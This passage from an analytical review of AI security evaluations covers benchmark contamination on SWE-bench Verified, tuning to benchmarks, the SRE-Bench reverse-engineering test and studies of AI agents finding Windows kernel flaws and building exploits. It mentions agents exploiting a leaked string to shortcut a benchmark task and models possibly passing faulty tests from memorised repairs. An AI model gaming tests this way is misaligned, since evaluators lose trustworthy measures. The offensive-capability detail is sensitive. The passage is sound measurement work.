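SWE-bench Verified offers more evidence on recall, since each of its 500 tasks has a published repair that a model may have seen. OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024 and explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, trying to draw out details that they could know only from training. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

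These examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated its extent in four small or mid-range models. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece, without showing the model any of the project's files, and looked for correct details that the model had not been given. Each model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%.

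Some correct details may be good guesses. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues found that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on this benchmark, but also up to 53% on outside projects.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much familiarity raises the score. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each fault, without changing the program's behaviour. These disguises lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest single effect. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguises left the success rate unchanged, although the agents needed more steps. The disguises themselves therefore do not seem to have made the tasks much harder.

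This is the best available estimate of the effect's size, but it doesn't separate recalling a repair from recognising the project, since new names make both harder. It may also be too low, because a model might still recognise a project's overall design. Stronger models may rely on memory less, or more, than the four that Chen and colleagues tested.

*The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to choose which code to show a model, checked whether its results were stronger for more popular projects, which models have probably seen more often. The correlation was weak, at about 0.12. But every project in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so comparing them with each other could not rule out contamination that affects them all.

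Faulty tests also complicate the scores. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description. Such faults lower the score of a model that works only from the description, but a model that remembers the repair may know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an unstated parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

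Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all with the same simple agent software. Vals AI has archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

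A score of 97.0% means Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks. If OpenAI's count is right and Vals AI used the same tests, the model passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 faulty tasks. It may have memorized their solutions. Newer models may also be better at guessing which names a project's developers would choose, and the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

Other evidence suggests that models do not simply copy remembered repairs. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, includes refactoring tasks, in which agents reorganise existing code. The average similarity between the agents' successful solutions and the developers' own was between 0.08 and 0.16 on two measures, far below what verbatim copying would produce. However, a model could remember the idea behind a repair and still write it differently.

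### Optimisation towards known tests

It is hard to tell from a rising score alone how much of the gain comes from optimising for the benchmark. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best single model solved 17.9% of CyberGym's main task when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real improvement. That is plausible, but depthfirst does not measure the tuning, and general progress could explain most of the earlier rise.

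Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for optimisation across many tests at once. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The full dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

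The study compared nine "optimised-for" benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. A benchmark counted as optimised-for if any of eight AI developers had published its own model's score on it at least once. The models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for group, which corresponds to two or three months of progress by the leading models. Random divisions often produced differences of similar size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result was not statistically significant.

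This is evidence against a large, general boost from optimisation, but it does not rule out a noticeable effect on one test. With an invented α of 3, a capability increase of 0.12 units would raise a model's score from 50% to about 59%. That gain would be within the range that Chen and colleagues measured by disguising code.

The comparison also provides little evidence about public targets specifically. The optimised-for group includes a private set of mathematics problems, FrontierMath, because developers report scores on it. Most of the unreported benchmarks could be just as contaminated as the reported ones, and the comparison would not show an effect that raises scores equally in both groups. The groups also differ in subject: the reported benchmarks are heavy on coding and mathematics, while the unreported ones include story writing and the factory-building game Factorio. A difference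 in capability could therefore reflect real specialisation.

The label is also crude, because a developer may tune a model for a benchmark without publishing the score, or publish a score without tuning for it. Ho and colleagues also left out systems built specifically for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified, so the data exclude some of the most likely cases of optimisation. Claude models did better on that benchmark than the formula predicted, which Ho and colleagues treat as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses on coding. Either broad coding skill or preparation for this benchmark could explain the higher scores. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, tests security, so the result may not apply to CyberGym.

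### New flaws, later dates and withheld tests

Testers who search for zero-days, as Carlini and colleagues did, avoid the problem of the model recalling a known flaw. The model may still recognise the program, which can help it even when the flaw is new. Such a search also yields a count of discoveries, not a success rate.

Another remedy is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training ended. Some of these tasks become too old to use when a newer model is trained on later data, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks that keep adding recent tasks remain small and cover few kinds of problem. A recent task can also come from an older project that was already in the training data.

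DeepBinary, the test on Windows components, shows how dates can limit the possible effect of recall. Kim and colleagues used a Windows version from December 2025 and cut the agents off from the internet so that they could not look up known flaws. As *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) points out for coding tests, this kind of restriction stops retrieval during the test but not memorisation during training, so Kim and colleagues also checked when Microsoft had fixed each flaw.

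The seven models made 248 findings, with a flaw counted once for each model that found it. The researchers reran every finding on a version of Windows from September 2026, where 110 still caused a crash. For the other 138, they identified the update that had stopped the crash and compared its date with the end of the model's training. For the three models with no published training cutoff, they used the release date of the trained parameters. In 26 cases the update was public early enough for the model to have learned from it. They added one more finding, by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because an October update had stopped the crash before that model's release.

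So at most 27 of the 248 findings, or 11%, could reflect a public fix, and the true number may be much lower. The share is 5 of 116 findings for GPT-6 Sol but 7 of 19 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, partly because the release date is a looser limit than a known training cutoff. Without the 27 findings, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 change rank.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the four models with published cutoffs were better at finding flaws fixed before those dates, as they would be if they relied on recall. The odds of finding a flaw fixed after the cutoff were 0.92 times those for one fixed before it, which is almost no difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.83, so the odds could have been about twice as high for the older flaws. Neither check covers familiarity with Windows itself, or flaws that someone had described publicly before Microsoft fixed them.

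Testers can also withhold the test material. OpenAI recommends password protection for published tests, along with canary strings, which are unique markers that help developers keep test material out of training data. Spence and colleagues go further and keep their programs private, but other researchers can ask them to run a model on the benchmark and report the results. Keeping the programs private prevents both recall and recognition of those written from scratch, as long as they stay secret.

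Withheld targets can still be unrepresentative. The programs in SRE-Bench average about 17,000 lines, while the largest commercial systems have millions, so a model's score on the benchmark could differ from its success on a router's firmware or a bank's payment software.

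## Understanding programs without their source code

Keeping a program private stops a model from remembering it, but the model then usually has no source code and has to reverse engineer a binary. If models are much worse at this than at reading source code, tests on open-source programs overstate what they can do with closed-source ones.

### What compiling removes

A developer might write a function called "check_expiry_date", name its variables "today" and "last_valid_day", and add a comment about leap years. The processor doesn't need any of this, and compilation turns the function into a series of simple instructions that move and compare numbers in memory. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CyberBinGym* that this removes the variable names, types, comments and source-level structure. Without the types, a reader can't easily see whether a number is a date, a price or the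 location of something else in memory.

Analysts use tools to recover part of what the source code would show. A disassembler turns the program's raw bytes into readable processor instructions, and a decompiler goes further and produces something like C code. The decompiled function should behave like the original, but its variables may be called "v1" and "v2". The tools also make mistakes, so analysts often have to run the program to check their reading of it.

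The way a vendor builds a program also affects how hard it is to understand. Compilers can optimise code, rearranging it to run faster. Static linking copies outside libraries into the program's file, so an analyst has more code to sort through. Besides stripping out symbols, some vendors add protection, for example by encrypting the program and decrypting small pieces only while it runs.

Skill at reading source code may carry over only partly to understanding programs without it. Names and comments make source code much easier to understand, and a model that depends on them may struggle without them. But working out what a loop or a calculation does takes much the same reasoning with or without the source code.

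### How SRE-Bench works

SRE-Bench tests how well agents understand binaries. It consists of the 19 private programs that Spence and colleagues wrote, which average about 16,900 lines and come in C, C++, Rust and Go. They fall into five groups:

- **Network protocols.** The agent gets a program that talks to a server in an unknown encrypted protocol, and has to write its own client for that server.
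- **File formats.** The agent gets a compression program that can only pack files, and has to write the matching unpacker.
- **Games.** Each game has six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play, and the agent has to trigger them.
- **Malware.** A harmless imitation of malicious software makes changes inside a sealed test environment. The agent has to write a tool that undoes them without damaging the user's other files.
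- **Firmware.** The agent has to take increasing control of a simulated device.

Each binary has six tasks of this sort, which a program grades. Each of the 16 non-firmware programs yields eight protected binaries and eight ordinary ones, which cover every combination of optimisation, symbols and linking. The three firmware programs yield two binaries each. This gives 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks.

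Spence and colleagues also had AI agents search the benchmark for shortcuts. In an early version of one program, the name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the binary, and an agent found the trigger with a simple text search. The researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

The 262 binaries are builds of only 19 programs, and a model that does well on one build of a game will probably do well on the others. The published error margins, such as ±0.14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, are about the size they would be if every binary were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

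### Results and missing runs

In the public-facing setting, Spence and colleagues tested eight models with the same simple agent software and the safety restrictions that ordinary customers face. Each run could take up to 500 steps and six hours. A binary counts as fully solved only if the model passes all six tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the lowest and highest share of all 262 binaries that each model could have solved, depending on how the missing runs would have turned out.

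| Model | Binaries graded | Mean score (of 6) | Fully solved, share of graded | Possible share of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | 56.9–87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | 30.5–33.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | 22.9–37.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | 12.2–14.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
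| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% | 0.8–17.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Graded" excludes runs in which the model refused to continue on safety grounds or exceeded its context window, the amount of text it can keep in view. A refusal gives the user no result, so the lower figure is the better guide to what GPT-6 Astra does for ordinary users. Its capability lies somewhere in the range. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of the others in either case, but the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 is less certain because their ranges overlap.

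The missing runs are also concentrated in certain groups. GPT-6 Astra had no graded runs on games or firmware, which account for 70 of its 81 missing binaries, so its 82.3% covers only protocols, file formats and malware. Including games would probably have lowered that figure, since they were the model's weakest group in a separate test without safety restrictions. For Claude Fable 5.1, the published averages are consistent only if nearly all of the 39 missing binaries were malware. It scored just 0.19 on the malware that was graded, so leaving out the missing binaries raised its mean score. With them included, it probably would not have overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol.

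Averages over all five groups hide other differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on network protocols (4.88 points to 4.84) but far lower on malware (2.06 to 5.72). Spence and colleagues suggest that strict grading makes the malware tasks harder, because a cleanup tool that removes only part of an infection earns no points.

### Symbols and protection

Optimisation and static linking, which usually make code harder for human analysts to understand, made little difference to the four strongest models. Removing symbols mattered more. The four weakest models lost 50% to 71% of their score, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 5.4 with or without them. The weaker models seem to rely on names to understand what a program does.

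Protection had a much larger effect. To isolate it, Spence and colleagues built optimised binaries without symbols and compared those that had the protective layers with those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.69 to 2.50 points out of 6, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, although each point cost about 1.5 times as much money as on ordinary binaries. The comparison includes at most 16 unprotected binaries per model, one for each program outside the firmware group, but the two large drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

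Claude Fable 5.1's overall result is therefore a poor measure of how well it copes without source code. It earned only 35 points on all the protected binaries together, enough for at most five full solutions. At least 55 of its 60 full solutions came from the other 112 graded binaries, so it fully solved about half of them. It got most of the available points on those binaries without source code or symbols, but failed when it also had to get past the protection.

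The ranking of the two models depends on the share of protected binaries in the test, because Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher on unprotected binaries and GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher on protected ones. With the scores above, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead overall if fewer than about 23% of the binaries were protected, but in SRE-Bench 49% are. A tester who wants to know which model is better at analysing router firmware, for example, would first have to find out how much of that firmware has comparable protection.

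### Whether skill with source code carries over

Spence and colleagues conclude that success in source-code security does not necessarily lead to success with binaries, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 do well on source-code tests elsewhere but fully solve less than a third of the graded binaries here. This evidence is suggestive, but they never gave a model the source code of the same 19 programs, and some of the tasks may be hard even with it. The file-format programs, for example, combine six modified compression algorithms with a custom error-correction method, and writing an unpacker for that would take skill even with the original code. The low scores therefore reflect the programs' protection and the difficulty of the tasks themselves as well as the lack of source code.

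The scores limit how much the source code could have helped, because no model can score more than 6. GPT-6 Astra earned 92.4% of the available points on its graded binaries, so the source code could have added at most 7.6 percentage points. The same reasoning gives the limits below for two earlier OpenAI models. The last column applies the earlier formula for the error of a public-only test, with a private share of 46.5%. It assumes the private programs resemble those in SRE-Bench and the public ones are equally hard but come with source code.

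| Model | Points earned | Most that source code could add | Largest overstatement by a public-only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 83.0 points | 38.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 38.6 points | 17.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.4% | 7.6 points | 3.5 points |

These are upper limits, and for the older models the real effect may have been much smaller. But they show how quickly such a bias can shrink. A tester who measured a large gap between source code and binaries with GPT-5.5 and used that gap to correct a score for GPT-6 Astra would make the score less accurate. The limit for GPT-6 Astra does not cover games or firmware, and could be higher for programs much larger than these.

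Two studies from 2026 compare the same targets with and without source code. In *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY*, Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026) used 329 known flaws in open-source libraries. They showed a model five similar functions, once as the original source code and once as decompiled code, and asked which one contained the flaw. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the model's accuracy when it also got a description of the flaw and the patch.

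| Model | Source code | Decompiled code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 75% | 12 points |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | 52% | 27 points |

The five models have similar scores on source code but very different scores on decompiled code, so a source-only test would have missed most of the difference between them. Liu and colleagues report smaller average losses, between 5 and 20 points, because their averages include a version of the test without the description. In that version, every model scored close to chance even with the source, so there was little accuracy to lose.

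The comparison may exaggerate the value of source code. The patch shows lines of the original source, so a model that also sees the original functions can simply look for matching names. The libraries are also public, and a model may recognise them more easily from their source. But the comparison may also understate the value of source code, because the model did not have to find the function in a large program, which might be harder in a binary.

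In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as agents on two small programs, RPC and Secrets, and scored each model's written explanation out of 7. In one condition, the decompiler returned its usual output. In the other, they altered the decompiler to return the original source code and changed nothing else. Each model made five attempts per program in each condition.

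With the source code, the average score rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets, or roughly a tenth of the scale. The rise was not statistically significant for the three models that Doria and colleagues class as frontier models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro, already scored at least 6.6 on RPC without the source code, so they had almost no room to improve. The three gained an average of 1.07 points on RPC, so the third, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have gained at least 2.6, which again suggests that the weaker model needed the source code more.

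The strongest models explained the programs about equally well with source code or decompiled code, but they read less of the program when they had the source. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K3 read 89% of the functions in RPC with decompiled code and 65% with the source. On Secrets, the share fell from 73% to 33%. A test that reports only success rates would miss this reduction in work, which could matter a good deal on a larger program.

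How a model receives code can matter more than whether it is source code. When Doria and colleagues put the complete decompiled program in the prompt instead of having the agent request it piece by piece, the average score on RPC rose by 2.09 points. Gemma 4's score rose from 3.2 to 6.8. Models that seem to lack skill with binaries may therefore be partly struggling with the tools.

### Results on other binary tests

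Success on one kind of binary is also weak evidence of success on another. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on 12 generated programs of 17 to 54 lines, most of which check a password or serial number. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of them within five minutes each, but fully solved only 10 of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench. Neither test provided source code, so the difference must have other causes, such as program size, protection and the tasks.

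Rankings also change between tests. In *ICALL-BENCH* (2026), agents must reason about how the functions in a binary call one another. Claude Opus 5 scored 81% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72%, the reverse of their order in SRE-Bench. The two models used different agent software in that test, which may explain some of the reversal.

It is less clear why agents fail. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 public contest challenges. On the hard ones, the agents typically recovered the program's structure but failed to understand its logic. Few of these runs succeeded with a larger budget or more reasoning, which Benkraouda and colleagues take as a sign that the models lacked the skill. In SRE-Bench's unrestricted test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving 5.8% of binaries on a first attempt to 55.8% when it could reason for longer. A low score on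 a test that uses binaries may therefore reflect a small budget, at least for some models.

### How much AI helps human analysts

People still analyse most closed-source software, so testers also need to know how much AI improves those analysts' work. The main controlled study is *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS. Its 48 participants were 24 self-described novices, who averaged two years of experience, and 24 self-described experts, who averaged six.

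Each participant analysed two programs, RPC and Secrets, which Basque and colleagues had written for this study. RPC imitates a server that accepts remote commands, and Secrets is an encrypted file manager. Each has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines. Participants had AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. They could read decompiled code but could not run the program, and they then explained in writing how someone could access a protected file. Two researchers scored the explanations out of 8.

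The main measure was points per minute. Novices scored 0.04 without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Experts showed no statistically significant change. Basque and colleagues conclude that AI brings novices up to the level of experts, because they found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts with or without it. But with 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

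The 98% measures speed and understanding together, so it does not mean that novices understood twice as much. The scoring may also have favoured AI help, because participants got a point for naming each of several standard algorithms. These made up three of the eight points for RPC and two for Secrets. Language models gave suitable names to 85% of the functions that contained standard algorithms, compared with 66% for people. On the other functions, models gave suitable names to 57% and people to 65%, which was not a significant difference.

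Experts showed a similar split. With AI, they got through four functions with standard algorithms much faster, but spent far longer on two with custom logic. Standard algorithms are public, and models have been trained on many versions of them. The bank's payment software presumably contains some standard algorithms, but much of it will be rules that exist nowhere else, so novices could well gain less from AI there.

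AI help also misled three participants, who reported a nonexistent memory flaw in RPC after the model suggested it. They spent more than twice the usual time on the functions concerned. Participants who more often asked the model to look for flaws tended to understand the program less well, although they may have asked because they were already stuck.

These results come from sessions in 2024 and 2025, which makes them old by the standards of the field. Participants could choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro or one of three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family, with GPT-4o as the default. The models mostly answered questions about one function at a time. Unlike current agents, they did not explore the program on their own.

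Doria and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, later gave the same two programs to agents working alone and compared the agents with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program. The scores are out of 7 because this version leaves out the extra point for a fully correct solution.

| Analyst | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
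| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest agents did about as well as the best people and took around 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Nobody worked with these agents, so the results don't measure uplift. But a novice who handed over the whole task would probably gain far more than the first study found, and an expert could save an hour. The finding that experts gain little is therefore probably out of date for programs of this size.

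It may still hold for larger or less familiar software. Basque and colleagues published the source code of both programs, and Doria and colleagues can't rule out that some models saw it in training. The agents' method also suits small programs. They read almost all of the code once and kept it in their context window, while people kept returning to the same functions. To see how far this method could work elsewhere, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries. The code of 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications would not fit even in a context window of a million tokens.

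## Finding flaws in closed-source products

A model that can explain a binary may still fail to find a flaw in it. Every task in SRE-Bench has a stated goal that the agent can reach, but someone searching a commercial product for flaws doesn't know whether there are any, or which of its thousands of functions to read first. The first evidence that AI models could succeed at this kind of open-ended search came from open-source programs. Evidence for closed-source products came later, and at first outsiders could hardly check it.

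### Anthropic's claims and later disclosures

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in smartphone firmware. They didn't name the products or say how many the model had examined, how many attempts it had made or how often it had failed, so readers couldn't work out a success rate to compare with the results on open-source programs. They promised to publish at least two of the findings, one on a smartphone and one on an operating system, once the vendors had dealt with them. Until then, outsiders had only cryptographic hashes of the documents describing those two findings.

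*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, gives larger figures that are no easier to use. It covers the programme that gave about 50 partner organisations access to the model. Together, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. They presumably had its source code, so the total is evidence about privately owned code more than about binaries. The report breaks down the results only for Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, where reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical.

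Outsiders can check Anthropic's figures on open-source software because the company keeps a public ledger of those findings. Garrity (2026) checked them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months after the programme began. Among findings rated for severity by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers only 51.3%. The ledger also listed 202 repaired flaws when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Nobody outside the company can run the same checks on the closed-source findings, which the ledger omits.

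Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Withholding the details of an unrepaired flaw is reasonable because attackers could use them. But disclosing the number of products tested or the number of failed attempts would help readers judge the claim without helping attackers.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports results from Anthropic on closed-source software, including the failures. The researchers gave models 21 flaws that Microsoft had repaired in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and 18 repaired flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox, whose source code is public. The models saw what each repair had changed, so they had to understand a known flaw rather than discover a new one. They had three attempts at each flaw.

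| Model | Software | Flaws triggered | Full attacks built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Windows | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 (38%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Firefox | 14 of 18 (78%) | 8 (44%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Windows | 15 of 21 (71%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Firefox | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 (11%) |

Neither model was clearly worse on the closed-source product, at least at triggering flaws. However, this isn't a fair test of how much source code helps. The models received Microsoft's short description of each Windows flaw but none for the Firefox flaws. A full attack on Windows had to take control of the whole machine, while one on Firefox only had to break out of the engine, which ran on its own outside the browser. Xiao and colleagues also included only Windows flaws that give a local user extra rights, because a program can check whether such an attack has worked. And with about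 20 flaws on each side, chance could easily account for a difference of two or three.

### A specialised agent on Windows services

The first of two detailed academic studies is *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026). It introduces SLYP, an agent that searches commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) Windows binaries for flaws, and compares it with two standard coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

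The targets were 20 components of ten Windows services, which are programs that run in the background. These components had 379 entry functions, which other programs can call, and 64 of them were vulnerable. All 64 had the same general kind of flaw, in which two calls that arrive at nearly the same time can corrupt memory.

In the discovery test, the agents had to name the vulnerable entry functions. In the validation test, they received 40 cases and had to write a program that made the service crash in each one, with a debugger confirming the crash. SLYP ran on the same models as the standard agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

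| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Crashes confirmed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Codex, basic tools | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex, SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Code, basic tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code, SLYP's tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |

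SLYP's best validation result is 27 of 40 (67.5%), while the standard agents scored zero. The standard agents could not have succeeded, because their basic tools let them read code but not run a test program against the service. Lee and colleagues therefore call the zero structural. When given SLYP's tools, the standard agents confirmed almost as many crashes as SLYP did.

A standard agent can usually compile and run open-source software straight away. A tester who moved the same agent to a closed-source product without adding tools might see its success rate fall sharply and blame the missing source code rather than the missing tools.

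SLYP's perfect discovery score of 64 out of 64 also needs some qualification. Lee and colleagues had no independent list of the flaws in these components, so they compiled one from the flaws that the three agents found and they confirmed by hand, plus those that other researchers had reported. The list leaves out any flaw that everybody missed, so SLYP may have missed some. For each component, they counted only an agent's best run out of three, and a user without the answers would not know which run was best. The agents also knew which kind of flaw to look for.

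AI looks better when compared with older methods. Lee and colleagues rebuilt and improved a conventional analysis program for finding this kind of flaw. Its best version found 35 of the 64 functions and raised 216 false alarms. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the six models they tried in SLYP, found 42 with seven false alarms. But Haiku confirmed only 5 of the 40 crashes, so a test of discovery alone would show a smaller gap between weak and strong models than a test that also requires proof.

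Lee and colleagues reported a total of 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft, including some in other services and in the kernel. The reports have led to 23 CVE IDs and $203,000 in bounties. Outsiders can look up these CVE records, but they could not look up such records for the claims Anthropic made in April about closed-source software.

### An open-ended search of the Windows kernel

The second academic study is DeepBinary, by Kim and colleagues, a team that includes all three creators of SLYP. Six of its twelve targets in the Windows 11 kernel handle file systems and disk images, three handle requests from programs on the same computer, and three handle network traffic. Each of the twelve targets contains between about 1,100 and 35,000 functions.

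In each session, an agent gets one target's binary, a disassembler, a debugger and two virtual machines (simulated computers). The prompt contains the target's name and an instruction to find every distinct crash that the agent can cause. The agent decides what to read and try, and continues until it has written three million tokens, the small units of text that models produce.

For each flaw, the agent must submit a program that crashes the kernel and a written explanation of the cause. An automated judge then runs the program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. If the kernel crashes at least once, GPT-6 Sol compares the explanation with the crash records. It also decides whether the flaw is new or shares a fix with one reported earlier in the same session.

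Seven models each had one session per target, for a total of 84 sessions and about 2,030 hours. They submitted 334 reports, of which 58 were invalid and 28 were duplicates. The table lists the other 248 as findings, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. The two middle columns, calculated from the results for each target, separate three components that read disk images from the other nine.

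| Model | Findings | In three disk-image components | In the other nine | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 99 | 17 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 39 | 17 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 19 | 6 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 11 | 8 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 9 | 6 | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 7 | 6 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 2 | 2 | $92 |
| All models | 248 | 186 | 62 | about $26,000 |

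GPT-6 Sol both judged the reports and produced the most findings, and a grant from OpenAI supported the experiments. To check for errors, Kim and colleagues gave the judge 30 genuine public reports and 30 reports with deliberately wrong explanations, and it classified all of them correctly. Claude Opus 5 reached the same verdicts except for one wrong acceptance. People also reviewed the results and corrected ten of the 334 verdicts. Favouritism could have had only a limited effect because a report needs a real crash. The checks do not rule out that the judge sometimes merges different flaws that cause similar crashes.

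The fixed token budget also affects the comparison. GPT-6 Sol made 51 findings in its first million tokens per target, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, so it was still making many findings when the sessions ended. Grok 4.7 made 18, 6 and 1. GPT-6 Sol had nearly three times as many findings as Grok 4.7 after one million tokens, and more than four times as many after three million. A longer test would probably have widened the gap further.

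### Missed, unknown and serious flaws

Microsoft's later updates provide a partial list of flaws against which to check DeepBinary's results. Of the 228 flaws Microsoft repaired between January and September 2026, the seven models together found 58 (about 25%), and GPT-6 Sol alone found 37 (16%). Some of the others may not cause a crash, in which case DeepBinary would not have counted them. Even so, a model can find over a hundred flaws in a product and miss most of those its vendor repairs in the following months.

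Of the 248 findings, 110 still crashed the September 2026 version of Windows, and these came from 70 distinct flaws. Another 120 sessions, in which GPT-6 Sol used different tools, brought the total to 146. Kim and colleagues count all of these as zero-days, but they have shown only that no update up to September had stopped the crashes. Microsoft may have known about some of the flaws.

More testing would probably find more flaws, so the total of 146 is a poor guide to how many these components still contain. Of the 146, 76 appeared only in the additional sessions, and 58 of those turned up in just one pass through the twelve targets. In the main comparison, only 16 of the 70 flaws were found by more than one model.

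Most of the 146 are not among the most dangerous kinds. Kim and colleagues classed 82 as able only to crash the machine and 43 as able to expose information. The other 21 might let an attacker run code or gain extra rights. In the main comparison, 64 of the 248 findings were of these two more serious kinds, but by September updates had stopped the crashes for 54 of those 64, usually by repairing the flaw itself.

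Neither academic study measures harm, because both stop at a crash on a test machine. An attacker would still have to build a working attack, reach real computers and avoid detection. Kim and colleagues valued the 248 findings at $661,000, but they calculated this from Microsoft's maximum standard bounty for each class of flaw, not from payments. The total also includes some flaws more than once, because each flaw is counted once for every model that found it.

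### How the choice of targets shapes the result

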